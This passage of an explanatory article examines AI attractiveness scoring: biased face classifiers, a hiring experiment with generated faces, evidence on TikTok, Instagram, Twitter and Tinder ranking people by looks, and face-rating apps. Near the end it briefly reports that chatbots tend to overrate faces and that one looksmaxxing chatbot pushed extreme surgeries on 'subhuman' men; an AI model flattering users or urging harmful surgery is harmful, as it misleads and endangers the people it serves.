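They then gave the faces to three programs that classify people as male or female. One of the programs, DeepFace, classified 68.7% of the "happy" women from version 2.1 as women, but only 11.3% of the "unhappy" ones. It classified men correctly at least 98.5% of the time, whatever the adjective. Another, InsightFace, classified only 1% of the "unhappy" Black women from version 3.5 as women.

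The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the sex in the prompt. Nobody checked whether people would take the generated faces for women's, so the generator could have caused some of the errors. But the third program, FairFace, recognised 91.3% of version 2.1's "unhappy" women as women, so most of those faces did show signs of being female that DeepFace missed. A system that uses such a program to check identity could reject women for looking unhappy or plain.

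### The hiring experiment

Generated faces can also change how people judge real ones. Alvero and colleagues asked 570 American adults to assess applicants for a customer service job. Participants first rated the same four candidates, which showed how strict each person was. They then rated 20 more, each with written qualifications and a photograph. Twelve of the photographs showed real people and were the same for everyone. The other eight were unedited photographs of real people, retouched versions of them, or AI-generated faces, depending on the participant's group, while the qualifications stayed the same. The researchers had picked the generated faces for their high ratings, which averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 2.99 for the real ones.

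| Faces mixed in with the 12 real candidates | Share of the 12 advanced to interview | Average trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited photographs | 77.4% | 5.22 |
| Retouched photographs | 78.2% | 5.23 |
| AI-generated faces | 72.5% | 5.00 |

Participants who had seen generated faces rejected about one more in every 20 real candidates and rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower on suitability for hiring. Participants rated the generated candidates slightly more suitable and trustworthy than candidates with unedited photographs, but were not significantly more likely to interview them.

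The most obvious explanation is that an ordinary face looks worse by contrast after several very attractive ones, but the effect did not grow as participants saw more generated faces, and it was no stronger for candidates who came immediately after one. The generated faces also differed from the real ones in polish, regularity and ethnic mix, any of which could have contributed to the effect. The retouched photographs can't show whether beauty alone was responsible, because retouching made the faces only slightly more attractive. An experiment with very attractive real people would separate the effect of beauty from the effect of AI.

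Alvero and colleagues state other limits. All the raters were American, and the 27 generators are not a random sample of those in use. The experiment covered one job and one session, and its statistical evidence was modest, with adjusted p-values between 0.011 and 0.037. The researchers deliberately chose very attractive generated faces, so they caution against assuming that every generator's ordinary output would have the same effect.

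## Platforms that rank people by looks

Image generators affect which faces appear in new pictures. Social media and dating platforms affect how many people see a real person's face. They use a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or people to show each user, and in what order. The accusation that platforms favour good-looking people combines four claims:

- Intent: the company wants users to see attractive people.
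- Scoring: the company has software that rates people's looks.
- Ranking: those ratings affect how many users see a person.
- Harm: people suffer as a result.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A company could own a scoring model and use it only in a beauty filter. It could also tell its employees to hide unattractive people, without using a model.

### TikTok's instructions to moderators

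TikTok distributes videos mainly through its For You feed, which can bring an unknown user a huge audience. In 2020 The Intercept's *TikTok Told Moderators to Suppress Posts by “Ugly” People and the Poor* published internal instructions for keeping certain videos out of that feed. Moderators had to look for faults such as "abnormal body shape", "ugly facial looks", dwarfism, an "obvious beer belly" and too many wrinkles. They also had to look for signs of poverty, including slums, cracked walls and old decorations, but could make an exception for beautiful rural scenery.

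The company's stated reason was a fear that such videos would make new users less likely to stay, especially when the person was almost the only thing to look at.

Josh Gartner, a TikTok spokesman, replied that the rules were an early and blunt attempt to prevent bullying, and that TikTok had stopped using them before The Intercept obtained them. The Intercept's sources said the rules were in use until at least late 2019. Both statements about timing could be true, but the explanation is harder to accept. The document did not mention bullying, and a rule meant to protect vulnerable people would have no reason to shield them from new users in particular. Gartner said the policies seemed the same as, or similar to, some that the German website Netzpolitik had already reported, which limited the audience of disabled, overweight and LGBT users. The Intercept said its documents also covered people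 who were poor, old or "ugly".

This is strong evidence of intent, because the company wrote down both the aim and the reason. It also shows that looks affected reach through moderators' judgements, not through a score. Users lost viewers when moderators held back their videos, which is a direct harm. Nobody outside the company knows how many users were affected, or how consistently moderators followed the instructions.

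### Kentucky's allegation about the feed

In October 2024 more than a dozen American attorneys general sued TikTok in complaints that quoted its internal documents in redacted passages. Kentucky's redactions were faulty, and Kentucky Public Radio recovered about 30 pages by copying and pasting the text (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr 2024, *States probed TikTok for years*). A judge then sealed the complaint.

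The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2024) alleges, in two paragraphs, that TikTok's algorithm "has prioritized beautiful people". It cites an internal "US Weekly Report" that noted a "high volume of … not attractive subjects" in the For You feed. TikTok then allegedly changed its algorithm to show fewer such people.

The ellipsis is in the complaint, so readers cannot tell which words the state's lawyers left out. The two paragraphs do not give the report's date, how the company decided who was unattractive, or what it changed. Employees could have judged the people in a sample of videos, or a model could have scored every face. The company could have used such a score to rank videos, or raised the ranking of professional-looking videos in general.

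News reports differed in how far they went beyond the text. Allyn and colleagues reported for the American broadcaster NPR that TikTok had retooled the algorithm "to amplify users the company viewed as beautiful". WKYU (2024), a Kentucky radio station, was more careful and described what the wording "seems to suggest". Showing fewer unattractive people could have a similar effect to promoting beautiful ones, but the complaint quotes no internal document that describes promotion.

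TikTok did not deny that the report existed, but its spokesman Alex Haurek said that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context" (Associated Press, *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). Readers could check his claim against the full report, but the documents remain confidential.

The lawsuit may not settle the matter either. Scott Circuit Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) allowed the case to continue, but at that stage the judge had to assume that the state's allegations were true. TikTok denies liability. The order lists the features that Kentucky challenges, including the personalised feed, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications. Ranking by looks is not on the list, so a court could decide the case without ruling on it.

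As evidence of harm, the Kentucky Attorney General relies partly on a 2022 study by Danielle Bissonette Mink and Dawn Szymanski, which linked TikTok use to body dissatisfaction. Part of the link ran through "upward" comparison, in which people compare themselves with others whose bodies they think are better. People who saw a lot of body-positive content, which is meant to counter body dissatisfaction, made more of these comparisons. The link could arise because TikTok makes people unhappy with their bodies, because unhappy people use TikTok more, or both. The study also looked at TikTok use in general, so it cannot show the effect of a change in ranking.

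The complaint also quotes TikTok employees who warned that some effects, which are filters that users apply to their own faces, "perpetuate a narrow beauty norm" and could harm users' wellbeing. The warning shows that the company knew beauty standards could hurt people, but it is not evidence about the feed.

### Attractiveness models inside the TikTok app

The leaked documents did not establish whether TikTok had software that could score looks. On 5 November 2026 the software engineer Ayo Omolewa announced that it did. Omolewa had extracted models from the TikTok app and converted them to run in a web browser, where anyone can upload a photograph and get estimates of age, sex, mood and attractiveness. The announcement, quoted in 24 Horas' *La herramienta que te dice qué tan atractivo podrías ser* (2026), reported a "significant negative bias against darker skin and older faces". TikTok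 has not publicly confirmed that the models exist or explained what they do.

An earlier study, *A Picture is Worth 500 Labels* (West, Thiemt and colleagues, 2024), makes the discovery more credible. The researchers examined TikTok's Android app by modifying a phone's operating system to record what the app did. Whenever the camera was on, even without a filter, the app looked for faces, estimated each person's age and the probability that the person was male, and saved the results in an encrypted file on the phone. The researchers also found code for detecting beauty, facial expressions and animals, but the app never ran it during their tests.

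These findings closely match Omolewa's. The app's models run on ByteNN, software made by TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, and Omolewa says the extracted models came from ByteNN too. Beauty and facial expressions correspond to two of Omolewa's four estimates, attractiveness and mood. The claim that the app contains a model for scoring looks therefore has fairly good support, though the company has not confirmed it.

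West and colleagues found the beauty code in the part of the app that applies face filters, so the score may have a harmless use, such as helping a filter decide how much to alter a face. They did not find out how either app used its models' results, so their work does not show whether the score affects ranking. They also warned that both apps seemed to do less when they detected the researchers' monitoring tools, so the beauty code might run on ordinary phones.

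Examining the app alone cannot show whether TikTok ranks videos by attractiveness, because recommender systems run largely on company servers that outsiders cannot inspect. TikTok could rank videos with a server model that nobody has extracted, and it could have an attractiveness model on every phone without using it for ranking. A researcher could check whether the app sends attractiveness scores to TikTok's servers and, if it does, whether videos with higher scores reach more people than otherwise similar videos.

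Omolewa also claims to have found more than 25 models that analyse how people use the app. According to 24 Horas' *Batería, movimientos y hasta si te duermes* (2026), the data include which videos people skip, the phone's battery level and whether its owner is lying down. Some models supposedly predict when a viewer is losing interest, so the app can request new videos. If Omolewa is right, these models are more likely than the attractiveness score to influence what people see, because their purpose is to hold attention.

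The size of the reported bias can't be judged yet, because the announcement did not include the number of faces tested or the gap between groups. The result is plausible, since the scorers in Alvero and colleagues' audit also ranked Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces last among generated faces. Because the tool is public, other researchers can repeat the test on a balanced set of photographs. If TikTok uses the score for ranking, a bias in it would reduce the audience of darker-skinned and older people. If the score only adjusts a filter, the bias would affect how much the filter changes their faces.

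The table grades the TikTok evidence against each claim.

| Evidence | Intent | Scoring | Ranking by that score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to moderators | Strong | None, since people judged the videos | None, since moderators cut reach themselves | Strong for the users affected, but their number is unknown |
| Kentucky's complaint | Moderate, from a partly quoted report | None, since the method is unknown | Weak, since the change might not have used a score | Weak, from a study of TikTok use in general |
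| West and colleagues' tests | None | Moderate, from code that did not run | None | None |
| Omolewa's extracted models | None | Fairly strong, though unconfirmed by TikTok | None | None unless TikTok uses the scores |

No evidence yet connects the instructions to hide "ugly" people, which date from 2019 or earlier, with the 2026 models. The company may now be hiding people it considers ugly automatically, but the rows together don't establish that.

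### Instagram's "aesthetics rating"

West and colleagues found a much larger set of scores in Instagram. When someone chose a photograph for a Reel (a short video), or recorded one, a model on the phone gave the image 512 scores between 0 and 1 before the person posted anything. Each score was for a "concept", including "aesthetics rating" as well as "beard", "wedding" and "giraffe". The app kept the ten highest scores for further processing.

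The researchers tested the model on computer-generated faces of Asian, Black, Indian and white men and women against plain grey backgrounds. They looked for concepts whose average score was above 0.15 in at least one group and differed significantly between groups. "Aesthetics rating" was highest for Black women.

The rating probably measures the quality of a photograph, as the aesthetic predictors do, rather than the beauty of the person in it. The same list contains "colHarmony", "colVivid", "balanceElements" and "RoT", which look like abbreviations for colour harmony, vivid colour, balanced elements and the rule of thirds, all of which photographers use to judge pictures. The model also associated Asian women with the Great Wall of China and Black men with rabbits, in pictures of faces that contained neither, so a high score for one group may be another accidental association.

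The study supports the claim that Instagram had software that scored the look of pictures. It does not show that Instagram scored people's attractiveness or used the picture scores to rank posts. Instagram's privacy policy allows the company to use the camera feature to personalise recommendations, but that is not evidence that it does so. The researchers also found a database on the phone with a column for an "aesthetic" score, in which every value was zero.

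Some companies state an interest in using such scores for ranking. Li and colleagues, who built LiveBeauty at Alibaba, name content recommendation as a use for face scoring. This shows that people in the industry regard the idea as useful and respectable, but not that Alibaba's platform uses face scores this way.

### How a recommender can learn looks from engagement

A platform can unintentionally favour attractive people, even without a beauty model. Most large recommender systems are built to predict engagement, meaning whether someone will watch, like, share or comment. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison sues TikTok for preying on young people* (2025), TikTok collects each user's likes, comments and viewing times, along with the subjects of the videos, and ranks content by how likely that user is to engage with it.

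The New York Times published a simplified formula from an internal TikTok document in *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021):

score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

P is the predicted probability that the user will take an action, E(playtime) is the predicted watch time, and each V is the value the company places on that action. The formula doesn't refer to looks, but if two people read out the same recipe and viewers watch the better-looking one for longer, the system will predict a longer playtime for that person's next video and place it higher.

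To make such predictions, a typical system represents every user and every video by a list of numbers. It multiplies the user's list by the video's, position by position, and adds up the results to estimate how well the video suits the user. Training adjusts the numbers until the estimates match what people watched. If the same users linger on many videos with good-looking presenters, those videos end up with similar numbers, even if nobody has labelled what they have in common.

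Looks can then affect a video's ranking before anyone has seen it. A new video has no record of likes, so the system may predict how viewers will respond from the pictures, the sound and the creator's earlier posts. If the pictures resemble those that held people's attention before, the video starts with an advantage. Part of the recommender then does the same job as a face scorer, but it learned from viewing time instead of ratings.

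Small differences in engagement can grow into large differences in reach. Suppose a platform shows a video to 1,000 people, then to ten more for everyone who watches to the end, and repeats this with each new group. If 10% of viewers finish the video, every round reaches another 1,000 people, for a total of 10,000 after ten rounds. If 12% finish it, each round is 1.2 times as large as the last and the total is about 26,000, so a completion rate a fifth higher produces an audience 2.6 times as large. Real platforms do not follow such a simple rule, but any system that rewards early success with more exposure has a similar tendency.

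A recommender that learns each user's habits could be kinder than a single beauty score, which leaves out private taste. It could find the viewers who like a face that most people would rate as ordinary. This works best for users with a long record on the platform. For new users and new videos, the system has to rely on what people in general liked, which again favours faces that suit shared taste.

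It is uncertain how strongly engagement favours attractive people. Kentucky's allegation counts against the strongest version of the argument, because TikTok would have had less reason to complain about a high volume of unattractive people in the For You feed if viewers' behaviour had already filled it with good-looking ones. But "high" may have meant only higher than the company wanted.

### The AlgorithmWatch experiment

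*Undress or fail* (2020), by the German non-profit AlgorithmWatch, is the best-known attempt to measure such an effect from outside the platform, though it looked at undress instead of attractiveness. AlgorithmWatch asked 26 volunteers to follow some of 37 professional creators from 12 countries, who mostly posted about subjects such as food, travel, fitness and fashion. A browser add-on opened Instagram at regular intervals and recorded the posts at the top of each volunteer's feed. The creators published 1,737 posts between February and May 2020.

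Software identified pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, or of bare-chested men, in 21% of those posts, but the share in the volunteers' feeds was 30%. Posts showing women in swimwear or underwear were 54% more likely to appear than chance would predict, and posts showing bare-chested men were 28% more likely. Posts of food or landscapes were about 60% less likely.

Instagram's owner, Facebook (now Meta), said the research was flawed and based on a misunderstanding of how Instagram works. According to the company, Instagram ranks posts by the accounts and content each user has shown interest in, not by things like the presence of swimwear.

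The objection is partly justified, because twenty-six volunteers cannot represent Instagram's users, and a few of them saw a mix of posts close to what the creators had published. If some volunteers had lingered on pictures of people in swimwear, the feed would have reflected their own behaviour. But a system that ranks by interest can learn that swimwear holds attention, so the company's description of Instagram and AlgorithmWatch's measurements could both be correct. The lack of a written rule about clothes does not help a creator who loses customers by staying dressed.

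AlgorithmWatch also pointed to a 2015 Facebook patent that described using features including gender, ethnicity and "state of undress" to predict how much engagement an image would get. The patent shows that the company's engineers had considered such features, but it is weak evidence about how Instagram ranked posts in 2020, because companies patent many ideas they never use.

### Twitter's automatic cropping

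Twitter's photo cropping is a better-documented case of software learning about looks from what people pay attention to, because the company tested its own system and published the results. From 2018, software trained on records of eye movements cropped large photographs in people's feeds to the part it predicted viewers would look at first. In 2020 users noticed that when a picture contained a white face and a Black face far apart, the preview often showed the white one.

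*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021), by the Twitter researchers Kyra Yee, Uthaipon Tantipongpipat and Shubhanshu Mishra, tested whether the platform's automatic cropping favoured some groups of people over others. They put photographs of two celebrities together and recorded which one the software cropped to. On Twitter's measure, the results differed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women over men and by 4% in favour of white people over Black people.

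Part of the problem was how the software chose the crop. It scored every point in the picture for how likely it was to attract the eye, then centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If one face scored 0.51 and another 0.50, the first appeared in the preview and the second was cut out.

In May 2021 Twitter began showing ordinary photographs uncropped in its phone apps. It then released the cropping code and offered prizes for finding further harms. Bogdan Kulynych, a doctoral student at the Swiss university EPFL, won by using an image generator to alter faces until the software scored them as more eye-catching. The changes often made the faces slimmer, younger, smoother-skinned and more stereotypically feminine, with lighter or warmer skin. MIT Technology Review's *How digital beauty filters perpetuate colorism* (2021) summarised the finding as a preference for "lighter, thinner, and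 younger" faces.

The contest entry shows how a system can reproduce a beauty standard its developers never asked for. Twitter had trained its cropping software on where people look, and neither the training nor the published tests used attractiveness ratings. The entry is good evidence that a person's looks affected what the software showed, but weaker evidence that they affected how many people saw a post, because the software only chose which part of a picture appeared in the preview.

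### Software that rates photographs as "racy"

Being attractive, or being a woman, can also reduce how many people see a person's posts. Many platforms use image classifiers to find sexual content, and some show high-scoring pictures to fewer people. For the Guardian article *There is no standard* (2023), Gianluca Mauro and Hilke Schellmann tested classifiers from companies including Google and Microsoft, and found that they tended to rate photographs of women as more "racy" than comparable photographs of men.

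In one test, Mauro posed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's classifier gave the photograph a 22% chance of being racy. When he put on a bra, the figure rose to 97%. The bra left less skin bare, so the classifier had apparently learned to treat a garment associated with women as a sign of sexual content.

On LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the journalists also posted one picture of two women in underwear and another of two bare-chested men. After an hour the women's picture had 8 views and the men's had 655. This suggests that LinkedIn limited the reach of the women's picture, but a single pair of posts cannot rule out other causes. Repeating the test with many pairs, posted at different times from similar accounts, would give much stronger evidence.

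AlgorithmWatch found that showing more skin helped women's posts reach people on Instagram, while The Guardian's test suggests that it reduced their reach on LinkedIn. Both can be true, because a recommender system may promote a picture that people look at while a separate classifier limits its reach because it seems sexual. Women who post pictures of their bodies for work, such as fitness instructors, may therefore gain viewers as they show more skin, then suddenly lose them at a threshold they do not know.

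### Tinder's desirability score

The dating app Tinder is the clearest case of a platform that admitted ranking people by a score. In 2016 Austin Carr reported in Fast Company that Tinder had an internal rating of each user's desirability, and its chief executive, Sean Rad, confirmed this. Employees called it the "Elo score", after the rating system used in chess. Tinder could calculate the score without analysing anyone's face, because users judge a profile each time they swipe right to like it or left to reject it.

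Tinder did not publish its formula, but the chess version shows the principle. If player A has rating a and player B has rating b, A's expected result is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400))

and a win raises A's rating by K × (1 − E), where K is a fixed number such as 32. Treating a like as a win, a user rated 1500 would gain 3 points for a like from someone rated 1100, 16 points for one from someone rated 1500, and 29 points for one from someone rated 1900. A like from a popular person therefore counts for nearly ten times as much as a like from an unpopular one. If popular people share a taste, that taste has the most influence on everyone's score.

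Sean Rad, a co-founder of Tinder, said that the app's rating of its users reflected more than looks. This must be partly true, since profiles also contain jobs, schools and a few lines of text. But photographs dominate a Tinder profile, and many people swipe within seconds, so the rating probably measured mainly attractiveness.

In 2019 Tinder announced that it no longer relied on the Elo score, a single rating of each user's desirability. It said that it adjusted the profiles each user saw whenever someone liked or rejected that user's own profile. This did not necessarily remove the inequality, because a system that responds to likes can still show popular people more often. The new system does have a better chance of respecting individual taste, because a single score ranks people in the same order for every user.

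### Measuring the effect of looks on reach

Attractive creators could get more views without a platform favouring them, because a video's views depend on both how many people the platform shows it to and how many of those people choose to watch. For example, if attractive creators get 50% more views than others with similar videos, and viewers are 20% more likely to watch an attractive person when shown the video, then the platform must be showing those videos 25% more often, since 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5. Outsiders can usually count a video's views but not how often the platform showed it. Creators can see some of these figures for their own posts, so researchers could learn more by collecting records from many volunteers.

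Attractive people's videos may differ in other ways, such as better lighting, more editing or a more experienced creator. A stronger experiment would keep the script, voice, setting and account history the same and change only the face, which AI video tools now make fairly easy. Researchers would post many such videos from new accounts and compare how often each appeared in a feed. The faces would need ratings from people, since the platform's own model or a public face scorer might rate them differently from the platform's viewers.

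Even a clear difference in that experiment would not show the cause, because the recommender might be using an attractiveness score or responding to the first viewers' behaviour. Timing could help to separate the two. A score calculated from the picture would affect how many people see a video in its first minutes, before many of them have reacted, while an effect of viewers' behaviour would grow as reactions came in. This test would be imperfect, because a recommender that has learned from similar videos can also favour a face from the start.

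The company could answer the question more directly by switching off its attractiveness model for a random group of users and checking whether the faces in their feeds changed. Companies routinely run experiments of this kind, and they can detect small effects. According to the Associated Press, Kentucky's complaint describes one in which TikTok found that a screen-time prompt cut teenagers' average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107.

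## Apps that give people a score for their face

Scoring apps sell people their own attractiveness scores, which platforms that rank people by looks have little reason to disclose. The user uploads a selfie and gets a number, then advice on how to raise it. Most of these apps grew out of looksmaxxing, an online trend for making oneself as attractive as possible that is popular mainly with boys and young men. *Inside the ‘looksmaxxing’ economy* (Sternlicht, 2024) reports advice ranging from washing your face to taking steroids or hitting your own jaw until the bone cracks.

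### What the apps score and sell

Umax, which launched in December 2023, is one of the most popular face-scoring apps. In 2024 it cost $3.99 a week, or about $207 a year, and gave users a new score out of 100 every week. According to the guide *Umax* from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, the app scores skin quality, eye shape, nose shape, face shape, the jawline and the upper jaw separately. It then suggests ways to raise the scores, such as trimming the eyebrows or using skin products.

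Umax's founder, Blake Anderson, told Sternlicht that the app had 7 million downloads and took in about $500,000 a month in subscriptions. At $3.99 a week, that is roughly 29,000 people paying all month, or fewer than one in 200 of those who downloaded it. Most users apparently either never paid or paid only to see their score once.

Competitors sell much the same thing. LooksMax AI offers men a rating and "personalized advice" in return for photographs. PSL, named after a rating scale that looksmaxxers use, promises "top-tier" attractiveness in 90 days and sells a routine and AI-made dating photos. QOVES, the company behind the study of four chatbots by Grandas and colleagues, is one of the more expensive services. *«У меня недостаточно хищный взгляд»* ("My gaze isn't predatory enough", 2026), by the Russian radio presenter Anna Kuletskaya, describes how a journalist paid QOVES $150 for a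 12,000-word report. The report called the journalist's face harmonious, then recommended a new haircut and suggested considering Botox, fillers and work on the chin.

Some apps also earn money from products that users buy. A Sunday Telegraph investigation, reproduced in the Australian Psychological Society's *APS in the Sunday Telegraph*, counted at least 26 rating apps. One of them, Level Max, confirmed that it may receive a commission when a user buys a product through a link. Such a company earns more if users believe something about their appearance needs fixing.

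Reporters' scores fit this incentive. One of the newspaper's reporters, a 21-year-old woman, got 89 out of 100 overall from Umax but 58 for "femininity". A colleague got 87 from a looksmaxxing app, along with advice to change their skin, lips and face "styling". A high overall score with one low mark can please customers and still leave the app something to sell them. Two reporters' results can't show that anyone designed the scores this way.

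### Contests between two faces

Omoggle is an online game that matches strangers at random on live video, scores both faces, and declares the higher scorer the winner, or "mogger". According to eSafety's *Omoggle*, winners gain points and losers lose them under an Elo-style system, like the one Tinder used. The ranks run from "molecule" through "normie" to "chad" and "slayer". Te Waha Nui's *Experts warn parents as Omoggle website appears in NZ schools* reports that a basic scan is free but the full face report costs money. Some players stream their matches, and viewers of such contests mock the low scorers in live chats, according to The Korea Times' *AI beauty ratings raise concerns for young people* (2026).

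Every swipe on Tinder added a new person's opinion to the rating, whereas software decides each match on Omoggle. Omoggle's ranks therefore mostly reflect the software's own scores, however many people play. eSafety also notes reports that camera angle and lighting easily change the result. Playing more matches would not correct this error, because a player with good lighting has the advantage in every match.

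### What is known about the models inside

The companies disclose little, but outsiders and rival developers have described several designs. One relies on geometry. A program marks points on the face and calculates measures from them. For example, it can find the angle of an eye from the positions of its inner and outer corners:

angle = arctan( rise from inner to outer corner / horizontal distance between them )

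An app can measure symmetry from points on the face, as Lee and colleagues did, and the sharpness of a jaw from the angle at its corner. A formula then combines the measurements into a score. The measurements may be precise, but the developer still chooses how much each one counts, as Birkhoff did when he scored polygons. Simple proportions also explain little of how people rate faces.

In *Mogged*, a developer who posts as eli_ozcan describes using an AI coding agent to analyse the code of Omoggle and a competitor, Mogwars. The agent reported that both sites use the same measures but convert them into scores differently, so the same face could win on one site and lose on the other. eli_ozcan cautioned that the agent might have invented the formulas. Omoggle locates facial features with a free Google tool that does not rate beauty.

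Other services use models trained on people's ratings. FaceAnalysis' *Free AI Face Analysis Test & Face Score* describes a model trained on thousands of natural, bare-faced photographs rated by 60 people, which fits the SCUT-FBP5500 dataset. If the model was trained on that dataset, an American user's score predicts how a panel in China would rate their face, which Alvero and colleagues found to be a poor guide to American ratings.

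A third design sends the photograph to a multimodal model. Umax ran partly on OpenAI's technology in 2024, and looksmaxing.fit's *Why your looksmax score changes every time. And why ours doesn't* claims that most apps ask a language model to rate the face. looksmaxing.fit sells a competing app, so its claim is weak evidence about the market. An app that works this way would probably overrate faces, as chatbots tend to. Chatbots built for looksmaxxing can also give brutal responses. White's *OpenAI featured chatbot is pushing extreme surgeries to “subhuman” men* reports that one was listed sixth in the lifestyle section of OpenAI's own catalogue.

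Developers don't need to build their own model. Perfect Corp sells access to its face analysis and tells customers they need no background in computer vision. It suggests having a language model turn the raw numbers into readable commentary. The confident commentary beside a score may therefore come from a model that had no access to the photo.

### How accurate and how stable the scores are

An independent test found that free rating sites ranked faces in roughly the same order as human raters. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Focus Group Rating of Facial Attractiveness* compared five sites' ratings of 40 computer-generated faces of white women with ratings by 24 doctors training as ear, nose and throat surgeons. The sites' average score for each face correlated with the doctors' average at 0.84, but the sites scored the faces higher, averaging 6.9 to the doctors' 5.0.

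The sites also used less of the scale. Their scores had a standard deviation of 0.9, against 1.8 for the doctors'. If both figures describe the spread across faces, the best straight-line conversion is

doctors' score ≈ 5.0 + 1.68 × (sites' score − 6.9)

When the sites give a face a 6, the doctors' predicted score is about 3.5, and when the sites give an 8, it is about 6.8. Someone who gets a 6 may think their face is slightly above average when the doctors would have rated it well below average. The study used only front-facing photographs of white women with neutral expressions, and it averaged the scores from five sites, while most users see a score from one.

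The same face can also get different scores, partly because of perspective. Suppose the corners of the jaw are 10 cm further from the camera than the tip of the nose. In a selfie taken 30 cm from the nose, the jaw appears at 30/40, or 75%, of its true size relative to the nose. From 1.5 metres away, it appears at 150/160, or 94%. The nose therefore looks 25% larger relative to the jaw in the selfie than in the more distant photo, and software that measures proportions from a flat picture will get different results unless it corrects for distance.

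There are few controlled tests of the commercial apps. The journalist Ariane Sherine tried one of the five sites on herself for Digital Camera World's *AI can measure how attractive your photos are*. In *Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Algorithm*, Klepetko, Dorffner and colleagues (2026) slightly shifted, rotated and recoloured each photograph to test a model they had built for cosmetic clinics. For comparison, *The Influence of Different Light Angles During Standardized Patient Photographic Assessment* had 27 people judge the same faces under different lights.

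| Judge | What changed | Effect on the score | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating site | Sherine put on makeup | 7.39 to 8.51 out of 10 | about 11% |
| Rating site | Sherine kept the makeup on, in bad light | 8.51 to 7.39 out of 10 | about 11% |
| Clinic model | Small edits to one photograph | Standard deviation of the scores | 4.7% |
| 27 people | Light moved by 60° | 0.16 on a five-point scale | 4% |

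Bad light cancelled all of the gain from makeup. Sherine's test used a few pictures of one woman, and the pictures may have differed in other ways. The people in the lighting study saw careful clinical photographs rather than selfies. Still, a change of 1.12 points is larger than the standard deviation of the five sites' scores across 40 women.

The clinic model is probably better than most apps. Its scores correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings of 30 people on 1,795 new photographs, though less closely for Black faces (0.83) than for white ones (0.92). It would still be a poor way to track weekly progress. On a 100-point scale, its scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points under small edits, so the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2 × 4.7, or 6.6. If the errors follow a bell curve, an unchanged face would gain five or more points from one score to the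 next about 23% of the time. Real selfies also differ in angle, expression and distance, so the true figure is likely higher.

PSL's store listing claims that half of users "see results in week 1". If a result means a higher score, then by the same arithmetic about half of users would get one by chance alone.

looksmaxing.fit advertises a solution, which is to crop every photograph the same way, score it against written criteria, remove the randomness from the model, and take the median of three runs. This should give one photograph the same score twice. It would not give one face the same score in two photographs, which is what a user following a 90-day routine needs. A program that gave everybody a 7 would also pass the company's test. FaceAnalysis more usefully advises uploading three to five pictures of the same person, although five selfies taken in the same bathroom will share the same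 bad light.

### Why a number weighs more than an opinion

Dawn Branley-Bell, a psychologist at Northumbria University in England, argues that people hear "unattractive" as one person's opinion, while a "4" from software feels like the result of a scientific analysis. For example, when an acquaintance would not accept that he was ugly, the developer eli_ozcan built a scorer to prove it to him.

People can also track a number, so it can become a goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term value capture for cases where someone with rich, loosely defined values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, often a number, and the simplified version takes over. In one of Nguyen's examples, a person buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count.

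Face scores can easily distract people from what they want, because people usually want to be attractive for the sake of something else. Dillon Latham, a looksmaxxing influencer, started working on his appearance at 17, after his girlfriend left him. An app can't measure whether someone will be loved, but it can score their jaw every week, and they may then focus on the jaw. Kuletskaya averaged 7.7 across several apps that disagreed about what was wrong with her face. She immediately wondered why it wasn't an 8, but would have had to pay to find out.

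Scoring apps could plausibly cause value capture, which would change what their users want. For example, users who had wanted clearer skin might begin to judge their skin by the score. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

An overall score also doesn't show which aspects of attractiveness it leaves out. In NewBeauty's *Dangers of AI attractiveness scanners*, a writer tried an app that gave its highest mark, 8.6, for a quality it described as making the face look trustworthy and approachable, and its lowest, 5.2, for the hairline. The app included a caveat that attractiveness also depends on expression, movement and presence, "which a still photo cannot capture", but the overall score was still low.

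### The case for the apps

Anderson argues that telling everyone to love themselves exactly as they are is "a dangerous mindset", and that self-improvement brings benefits over a lifetime. Much of Umax's advice is sensible, such as starting a skin care routine. A score can make such a routine less of a chore, as a running app does for running. But this defence works only if the score depends more on the routine than on the lighting in the photo.

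Some people also want a blunt answer that their friends may be too polite to give. Teenagers upload pictures to chatbots and ask them to "rate me really harshly", according to CU Anschutz's *Why are teens asking AI to rate their faces*. Asking software is also less embarrassing, provided that it keeps the picture private. eli_ozcan's scorer runs on the user's own device because the developer did not want photographs sent to a company's server.

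These apps are probably best used for choosing between pictures. Someone who wants a good profile photograph only needs to know which of five pictures people would prefer, so the scores only have to put the pictures in the order people would. The developer of WannaModel, which compares users' photographs with modelling pictures, writes, "A face score is a statement about a photograph, not a person." But the site also tells users where they rank among 2.4 million analysed faces, which encourages them to read the score as a judgement of themselves.

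### Evidence of harm

Clinicians are worried about the effects on young people. Tom Hildebrandt, an eating disorder specialist at Mount Sinai in New York, told Sternlicht that young men can get into a loop where the more they hear they aren't good enough, the more of this feedback they consume. Erika Penney, president of the Australia Clinical Psychology Association, reports young patients with anxiety and worries about eating and body image, which may be linked to frequent comparisons. In Michigan Medicine's *What is looksmaxxing?*, an adolescent medicine specialist describes people measuring their features in millimetres and argues that making them feel worse increases engagement.

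These reports show that some patients are distressed about their looks, but they don't show what caused the distress. Clinicians mostly see people who already need help, and the share of male patients was growing before the apps existed. In 2024, when Umax was seven months old, the New York psychologist Sera Lavelle said her patients had gone from mostly women and girls to an even split between the sexes over about ten years.

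Surveys have a similar weakness. The Australian Psychological Society's *It's official* cites a survey in which more than half of 12- to 18-year-olds believed social media made them dissatisfied with their bodies. The question covered social media as a whole, and teenagers may be wrong about the causes of their own unhappiness.

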